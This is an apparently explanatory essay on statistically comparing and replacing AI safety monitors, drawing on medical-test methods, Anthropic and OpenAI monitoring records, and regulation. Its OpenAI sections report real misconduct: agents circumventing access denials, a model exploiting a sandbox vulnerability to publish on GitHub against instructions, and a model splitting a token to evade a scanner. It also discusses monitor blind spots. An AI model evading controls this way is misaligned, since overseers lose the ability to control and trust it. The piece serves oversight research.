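*Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) discusses how errors in the reference test affect such studies. In simulations reported in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, a test's apparent performance fell steadily as doctors became less certain which patients were ill. In a paired comparison of monitors, errors by the same reviewers can instead make one monitor look better and leave the other almost unaffected.

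The cheapest remedy is to send only the 55 actions labelled harmful each day to a second reviewer. If that person also mislabelled 1% of harmless actions as harmful, and the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, the apparent catches would fall to about 10.3 for the candidate and 5.1 for the deployed monitor. Independence is a generous assumption, since some harmless actions look alarming to everyone. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first's mistakes, the counts would be 25 and 10, and the candidate's lead would still be three times its true size.

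The owner can also correct the counts arithmetically. If reviewers recognise a share s of harmful actions and wrongly condemn a share e of harmless ones, then

true harmful share = (apparent harmful share − e) / (s − e).

With e = 1% and s = 100%, this turns 40 and 15 back into 10 and 5. But the result is very sensitive to e. An owner who believed that e was 0.8% would calculate a lead of nine catches, and one who believed it was 1.2% would calculate a lead of one. Estimating e to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 actions already known to be harmless. Even if the owner knew e exactly, chance variation in the number of mistakes would remain, so they would need nearly four times as many days of data as with perfect reviewers.

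Second review and correction work better together, because the review removes most of the mistakes and leaves much less to correct. The owner can estimate the reviewers' error rates by mixing actions of known status into their queue, as long as those actions are as hard to judge as the real disagreements.

### What both monitors miss

Labelling only flagged actions is enough to measure the five-catch difference between the monitors but not their miss rates, because the ten harmful actions a day that both miss go unlabelled. The table shows how much the miss rates would change if both missed more or fewer than ten.

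| Harmful actions missed by both | Incumbent's miss rate | Candidate's miss rate | Candidate's net extra catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 6% | 5 |
| 10 | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| 100 | 58% | 55% | 5 |
| 910 | 92% | 92% | 5 |

The break-even cost ratio is 400 in every row, so an owner choosing between these two monitors only by expected cost doesn't need to know what both miss. They would need to know it if they had promised to miss no more than 15%, or had to decide whether either monitor is good enough to rely on.

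Doctors face the same difficulty when they compare screening tests, because they cannot order a biopsy for everyone who tests negative. In 1987 Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor proposed verifying only the people who test positive on the old test or the new one. That is enough to calculate the ratio of the two tests' sensitivities and to apply McNemar's test. In the example, the sensitivity ratio is 85/80, so the candidate catches 6% more harm than the incumbent, however much harm there is in total. The ratio of false-positive rates is 7,000/5,000, or 1.4. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls this a paired screen-positive design, which is the same design as shadow running.

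Sometimes nobody can give both tests to everyone. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, study trials that randomly assign each person to one test first and give the other test only to those who are positive. Their example is a cervical cancer trial in which more women dropped out when a health worker was to take the sample than when they could take it themselves. If the women who dropped out were at higher risk, the two groups no longer had the same amount of disease, and comparing the number of cases found in each would be unfair. The paper's solution compares two shares instead:

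relative sensitivity = (share of the old test's confirmed cases that the new test also catches) / (share of the new test's confirmed cases that the old test also catches).

For the company's monitors this is (75/80) / (75/85), which again equals 85/80. The formula would be useful to an owner who puts the candidate in charge of half the users, because attackers may not be split evenly between the halves. It still assumes that the harmful cases in both halves are equally likely to trigger both monitors, and that assumption would fail if the attackers in one half had adapted.

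### Looking for shared misses

*Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes medical trials that find some of the missing cases by following up people with two negative results and testing those who later develop symptoms. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* explains that investigators count the remaining undiagnosed cases as healthy. A company's incident reports work in the same way. If they revealed three of the ten shared misses, the incumbent's miss rate would appear to be 14% instead of 20%. Comparing monitors by AUROC would not avoid the problem, since hidden cases can distort the two curves by different amounts. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that researchers can choose the worse test as a result.

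Estimating the shared misses from the catches, on the assumption that the monitors miss things independently, will usually give a number that is far too low, because two versions of one monitor tend to miss the same actions. Here the estimate would be 5 × 10 / 75, or about 0.7 a day, but the true number is ten.

It is better to label some of the traffic that neither monitor flagged, mostly actions that scored just below the threshold. In a review of methods for incomplete verification, Alonzo explains that the resulting bias can be corrected when the choice of cases to verify depends only on recorded data, such as scores. The owner therefore has to give every unflagged action, even the lowest-scoring, some chance of selection and record that chance.

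Sampling by score helps reviewers find more misses, but it is a poor way to prove that few remain. Suppose six of the ten shared misses are among the 1% of unflagged actions with the highest scores. Reviewers could find all six by labelling about 9,900 actions. If they also labelled 10,000 of the remaining 982,000 and found nothing harmful, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 295 harmful actions a day among them. After nearly 20,000 labels, the incumbent's miss rate could still be as high as 80%. Lowering that limit to ten harmful actions a day would take about 295,000 labels from the low-scoring traffic alone.

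The owner can also plant harmful cases in the live stream and count how many each monitor catches. Because the owner knows which cases were planted, this also reveals the ones both monitors miss. If the incumbent catches 240 of 300 planted cases, its estimated miss rate on that kind of case is 20%, with an interval of about 16% to 25%. The owner must make sure that a planted action has no effect if it gets through, and keep planted cases out of the counts of real harm.

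Planted cases have the same weakness as other staged cases, but they also test the whole system. A monitor that does well in offline tests may fail in deployment because the live software cuts off long inputs or delivers flags too late.

### Outcomes that blocking hides

When the incumbent blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. If the company uses actual damage as its label, this biases the comparison against the incumbent, and the bias grows as the incumbent prevents more harm. The incumbent's 80 catches cause no damage, so they all look like false alarms. The ten harmful actions that only the candidate flags go ahead and cause damage, so they count as correct catches for the candidate. The disagreements then split 10 to 0 in the candidate's favour instead of 10 to 5.

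Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, analyse the same bias in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. If doctors arrange extra care for patients the model rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients return. The model's high-risk predictions then seem less accurate than they were, and its low-risk predictions seem more accurate.

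One remedy is to judge the model only on untreated people. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that this can detect a decline in performance if the analyst compares patients with similar predicted risk instead of calculating one overall error rate. The method requires that the treatment decision depend only on recorded information, or that any unrecorded influence on it have a constant effect over time. The researchers also point out that better algorithms are harder to monitor this way, because almost all high-risk patients then receive treatment.

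A monitor that blocks everything above its threshold is the extreme case, because no flagged action ever runs. The company has three ways to learn what flagged actions would do. Reviewers can judge each blocked action, though this reintroduces their errors. The system can run the action in a sealed copy of the workspace, as the Caper monitor does, though the copy will miss some effects on the outside world. Or the company can let a small random share of flagged actions through, which is defensible only if the possible damage is slight and reversible.

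The company should judge both monitors' flags by the same method, whichever it chooses. If it judged the incumbent's flags by opinion and the candidate's by actual damage, the two sets of labels would not be comparable.

Blocking also changes the rest of the session. After a block, an agent looks for another route, so the candidate scores a session that the incumbent has already shaped. If the candidate would have stopped the agent at its third step, the fourth to tenth steps would never have happened as recorded. The candidate may still flag several of them, and so seem to raise many more alarms than users would see. The owner can limit this error by comparing each session only up to the first action on which the monitors disagree, but can't know what would have happened after that point until the candidate's own decisions take effect.

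### Declaring the change in advance

A developer usually retrains a monitor to fix a particular problem, such as missing a new way of deleting databases. The owner may then want evidence that the retraining changed decisions about database commands and very little else. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose that the developer declare which cases the update is meant to affect, called the declared change envelope, before training. The developer also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the envelope afterwards. Leakage is the share of cases outside the envelope on which the old and new models make different decisions, whether for better or worse.

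Measuring leakage requires decisions from both models but no labels. It also avoids a weakness of DISCERN's first tier, which cannot certify an update that is meant to change many decisions. One of Usama and Qadir's updates had an envelope covering 8.9% of cases and changed 23.7% of the decisions inside it, so the models would have disagreed on at least 2.1% of all cases even if nothing had leaked. Those intended changes don't count toward a limit on leakage.

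To certify leakage below 2% with 95% confidence, an owner needs 451 unlabelled cases from outside the envelope if none of the decisions on them changes. A test for a single tolerance chosen beforehand needs 172. Both methods remain valid when the owner checks repeatedly. By contrast, when Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary confidence limit after every five cases, 33% of simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2% were wrongly certified.

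Their experiments used language models answering mostly multiple-choice questions, not monitors. Updates that were meant to be narrow had wide effects. When an update taught a model a subject or a labelling rule, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were inside the envelope. Overall accuracy can hide this. One medical update raised accuracy outside its envelope by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of the decisions there changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

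Their most effective remedy was to penalise the new model during training for departing from the old model's answers on unlabelled questions. This resembles the imitation training that Xie and colleagues used to reduce negative flips, and in a monitor it carries the same risk of preserving old misses. The penalty cut the medical update's leakage from 9.9% to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on its strength, but on one of the two main models it also erased part of a small medical gain.

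The company would need far stricter tolerances. Leakage of 2% could change nearly 20,000 decisions a day, about five times the monitors' total disagreements. Checking a limit of 0.01% would take about 37,000 actions with no changed decisions, which is less than an hour of traffic. But even that limit allows almost 100 changed decisions a day, which could include all 80 of the incumbent's catches.

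Some of these changes may be like those Kübler and colleagues saw when they reran an unchanged model. In Usama and Qadir's tests, grouping the inputs differently changed about 0.7% of one model's decisions. Two runs of a monitor that unstable would differ on about 7,000 decisions a day, more than the company's two monitors do. The real figure should be lower, because most harmless actions probably score well below a monitor's threshold. The owner can measure it by shadow running a second copy of the incumbent.

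A leakage certificate is therefore most useful for rejecting a candidate that has changed much more than its developers intended. To check for lost catches, reviewers should read the flags outside the envelope that the candidate would drop. The company has at most 1,005 of these a day, and its staff already read them.

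## Records from monitors in use

Shadow running ends when the candidate replaces the deployed monitor. After that, the owner learns about the new monitor from its flags, the sessions it stopped and the incidents people report. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such records.

### Auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, using two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with 0 for a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained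 an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These were real projects, unlike those in the study of 1,053 paid testers, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, it would have found serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would show a higher rate of serious harm per session if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, which could happen just because they run longer. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions. Chance would be a poor explanation for the gap if Anthropic graded 1,000 sessions in each mode, but could easily explain it if Anthropic graded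 100.

The pipeline may also miss the same kinds of harm that auto mode misses. In an invented example, agents attempt 70 obvious and 30 subtle harms in each mode. Manual approval lets through 60 of the obvious harms and 26 of the subtle ones, while auto mode lets through 4 and 22. If the pipeline flags 90% of the obvious harms that got through and 20% of the subtle ones, it finds about 59 harms under manual approval and 8 under auto mode. The true totals are 86 and 26, so auto mode lets through about 30% as many harms as manual approval, rather than the 14% implied by the pipeline's counts.

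Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. Companies with sensitive code, which a leak would harm most, are probably less likely to agree. The grading also adds errors. If the grader wrongly found serious harm in 1% of harmless sessions, the true shares would be about 5.4% and 1.4%, and auto mode's relative advantage would be larger than measured.

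The hardest problem is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so manual sessions may include more work on those systems. Suppose 30% of the flagged manual sessions and 10% of the flagged auto mode sessions touched production, and that in both modes serious harm occurred in 20% of the sessions that touched production and 0.4% of the rest. The overall shares would then match the published 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer. The gap at lower severities counts against this explanation, but riskier projects could produce more harm of every severity.

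"Manual approval" also includes actions that nobody reviewed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode does not apply these broad rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that manual users had approved in advance.

Random assignment would remove the differences between the people in each group. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it could have switched a random half of accounts first and the rest a few weeks later. It would then have compared accounts by the default they received, even if users changed it back, because users who do so are unlikely to be typical. If 1 manual session in 1,000 contained serious unrequested harm and auto mode reduced that by 60%, about 30,000 sessions in each group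 would give 80% power to detect the difference, assuming everyone kept the assigned mode. Anthropic would still have needed to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to look for harm that the pipeline missed.

Simple counts of blocked actions are even harder to interpret, because they don't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But at the 0.4% false-positive rate from Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure. The refusal rates that Anthropic published for its Constitutional Classifiers have the same limitation.

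### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the latest version of OpenAI's monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session of the company's internal coding agents, including their chain of thought, within 30 minutes after the session ends. The monitor assigns a category and a severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases.

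Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of what an agent did). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during red-teaming by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

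These records don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful trajectories there were. If OpenAI monitored 30 million trajectories without an alert at the highest level, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that such alerts occur less than once in 10 million trajectories. That limits the rate of scheming itself only if the monitor catches some of it. If it catches half, the upper limit is one in 5 million.

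The employee reports are better evidence because they came from a separate source. If there were 20 reports (an invented number) and the monitor had caught the misbehaviour in all of them, that would put its miss rate below 14% for misbehaviour that employees notice. Employees are less likely to notice an agent that hides its actions, and the monitor may also find such an agent harder to catch. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended traffic. The latest monitor had a perfect score in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI describes that test as easier than real use in several respects.

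Alert totals are also a poor way to judge a replacement. Suppose OpenAI installed a new monitor and moderate alerts rose from 200 a month to 300. The new monitor might be catching more harm or raising more false alarms, or the red team might have been busier. The agents' behavior can also change. One agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it in small, harmless-looking steps. OpenAI then rewrote the instructions that had encouraged this, and similar incidents became rarer. An owner who compared alerts before and after that change could mistake better-behaved agents for a worse monitor.

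Stored trajectories allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI can run an old and a new monitor on the same five months of sessions and have people label the cases where the two disagree. This works particularly well for a monitor that reads sessions after they end, because its decisions did not alter the recorded sessions. It is less reliable for auto mode, which changes what the agent does next by blocking actions.

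OpenAI also doesn't retire its old monitors just because it has a new one. A team member said the company checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including some built on older models. The team member was responding to a concern that a scheming model might protect itself if it were its own monitor.

An owner who keeps an old monitor running can count the confirmed cases that only it flagged. If there were none among the last 300, the owner can be 95% confident that the old monitor alone would catch less than 1% of future cases, provided they resemble past ones. That would normally be a good reason to stop paying for it. But if the old monitor is there in case the newest model stops flagging its own misconduct, then having caught nothing the others missed so far is only a weak reason to remove it.

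### Replacements after an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes safeguards that the company rebuilt because the old ones had failed. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. In another, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran.

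Many safety controls check one action at a time, and each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

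Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI gives no counts, but it says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and it judged every miss to be of low severity.

A test like this shows whether the new monitor would help with the failures that prompted it. OpenAI chose environments where things had gone wrong, so the test shows little about harms that the old safeguards already stopped. An owner in a hurry after an incident should also run the candidate on cases the deployed monitor has already caught, which takes little extra work.

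OpenAI re-ran the environments, and it warns that the model would not necessarily repeat the same misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the company could not rebuild the environments perfectly. If an agent misbehaves in 40% of re-runs, running 20 environments once each gives about eight chances to test the monitor, while scoring the original recordings would give all 20. But only a re-run can show what the agent does after the monitor intervenes, so an owner has reason to do both.

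A miss can be serious even when it is rated low-severity. In one of OpenAI's low-severity examples, the monitor missed a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on the pod where it was working (a pod is a small group of programs running together on a shared cluster). The command timed out and never ran. Grading misses by what the action would have done gives a better idea of how much harm the next one might do.

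OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. The improved training may partly explain this. OpenAI could also have missed circumventions that the new monitor failed to flag, because the monitor was one of its main ways of finding them. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. The replay result applies only to the version OpenAI tested, so each loosening calls for another replay.

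A replay can use ordinary traffic as well as past failures. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that were broadly representative of recent use, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI was testing the model rather than a monitor, but a monitor's owner could score the new answers with both the incumbent and the candidate to see how each monitor's flags are likely to change when the guarded model changes.

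### Releasing a replacement in stages

A candidate that passed every earlier test can still fail once its decisions take effect. Agents may respond to a blocked action by trying something worse, or users may switch the monitor off. Software teams limit the damage from failures like these with a canary release, in which a new version first handles a small share of traffic. The share then grows in steps unless a stopping rule is met, in which case all traffic returns to the old version.

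The table shows one possible schedule for the invented company, assuming that the company assigns accounts at random and that the error rates don't change.

| Share of accounts | Days | Harmful actions | Candidate's misses | Incumbent's misses on the same traffic | Candidate's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 140 |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 7.5 | 10 | 3,500 |
| 50% | 10 | 500 | 75 | 100 | 35,000 |

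The first stage can detect only faults that affect harmless traffic, because two harmful actions are far too few to show how often the candidate misses them. If the company decides beforehand to stop at 180 false alarms, it will almost never stop this candidate by mistake, but it will almost always stop one that raises twice as many as expected, perhaps because agents keep retrying blocked actions.

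In the second stage, the company can set a rule for reported incidents. Suppose one miss in three is reported, and the company returns to the incumbent after six reports. It would wrongly stop this candidate about 4% of the time. If the candidate actually missed 40% of harmful actions, the rule would stop it only about 65% of the time. Fixing the number in advance matters because a team that wants its candidate released can usually find a reason not to count the sixth incident.

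By the third stage, the company can compare two randomly assigned halves of its accounts. Even if someone could find every miss, this comparison would need about 18 days to reach 80% power to detect the difference in misses. Scoring both monitors on the same traffic is far more efficient for counting catches, so the staged release is mainly useful for learning how agents and users react.

Assigning each account to one monitor, rather than assigning each action separately, stops an attacker from retrying a request until the weaker monitor handles it. An attacker with several accounts could still retry across them, which is a reason to limit how long both monitors are in use.

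Anthropic staged the August release of auto mode by type of customer. Auto mode was already the default for Anthropic's own staff. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through the API could still opt in, and Anthropic planned to switch them about a month later, once administrators had had time to review the change. Staging a release limits the damage if it is bad, but the early groups may differ from the later ones, so a low rate of complaints from individual developers is weak evidence about a large company's production systems. Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's gives a numerical rule for stopping.

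The owner can return to the incumbent quickly only if they have kept it working. One way to do this is to reverse the shadow run, with the candidate making decisions while the incumbent still scores the traffic. After an incident, the owner can immediately see whether the incumbent would have caught it. If the guarded model has changed in the meantime, the owner may need to correct an old probe's threshold or retrain the probe before using it again.

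The owner should also check that the fallback is better than the monitor it replaces. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but the paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Returning everyone to manual approval because of a fault in auto mode could therefore make things worse, unless the fault was very serious. Restoring the monitor's previous version would usually be safer, though it would reopen any gaps the new version had closed.

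### Rules for medical devices and banks

Medical device regulators have tried to set the terms of a replacement before it exists. In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an approved device may have to apply to the FDA again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan with their original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and assesses their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

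A plan does not cover every later change, and the FDA guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

This approach would suit routine retraining of an AI monitor. The invented company could write a plan that lets its developers add new attack examples each month and retrain, as long as the monitor's inputs stay the same. The plan would state how to set the threshold, which cases to hold back for the test, and how much worse a retrained monitor may perform than the incumbent and the original version. Giving the monitor access to the agent's chain of thought would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

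If a new jailbreak requires a change that the plan does not list, the company could lose weeks to a review while the attack continues. A plan for monitors therefore needs an emergency route for narrow fixes.

US bank supervisors once had a rule that came closer to directly comparing the incumbent with the candidate. *Model Risk Management*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, quotes the joint guidance of 2011 on "parallel outcomes analysis". A bank that adjusted a model was to test the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version against what actually happened. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. Banks often go further and run an alternative model, called a challenger, alongside the one in use.

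The supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the OCC also withdrew the handbook in a bulletin with the same title, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no passage on parallel outcomes analysis and does not require a challenger. It keeps outcomes analysis as part of validation and mentions comparison with other models as a way to assess whether a model is sound. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

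It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model as its monitor would therefore find no direct guidance here, though a simpler classifier could be covered. The supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

Parallel outcomes analysis tests the old and new versions of a model against actual outcomes. It works for a loan model because the bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, although it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have. A monitor's owner likewise never learns what the blocked actions would have done, and some harmful actions also go unnoticed. The owner can still compare the two versions, but has to use reviewers' labels and staged cases in place of the missing outcomes. Money-laundering detection is a closer comparison than lending, because successful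 launderers also hide what they did.

Other parts of the bank guidance carry over more easily. The 2026 version calls for critical review by people with enough independence and influence to force a change. For a monitor, this would mean that the team that trained the candidate does not also judge it. The guidance also warns about models that depend on the same data or assumptions, as two versions of one monitor usually do. Finally, it allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely.

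The Federal Reserve's older *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) gives the most useful advice for rare harms. Where a bank lacked the data to check a model properly, it told senior managers to take account of the model's limitations and consider compensating controls, such as restricting the model's use or relying on other models as well. A company with too few harmful cases to compare its monitors could similarly take away its agents' permission to delete production data while it collects more cases.
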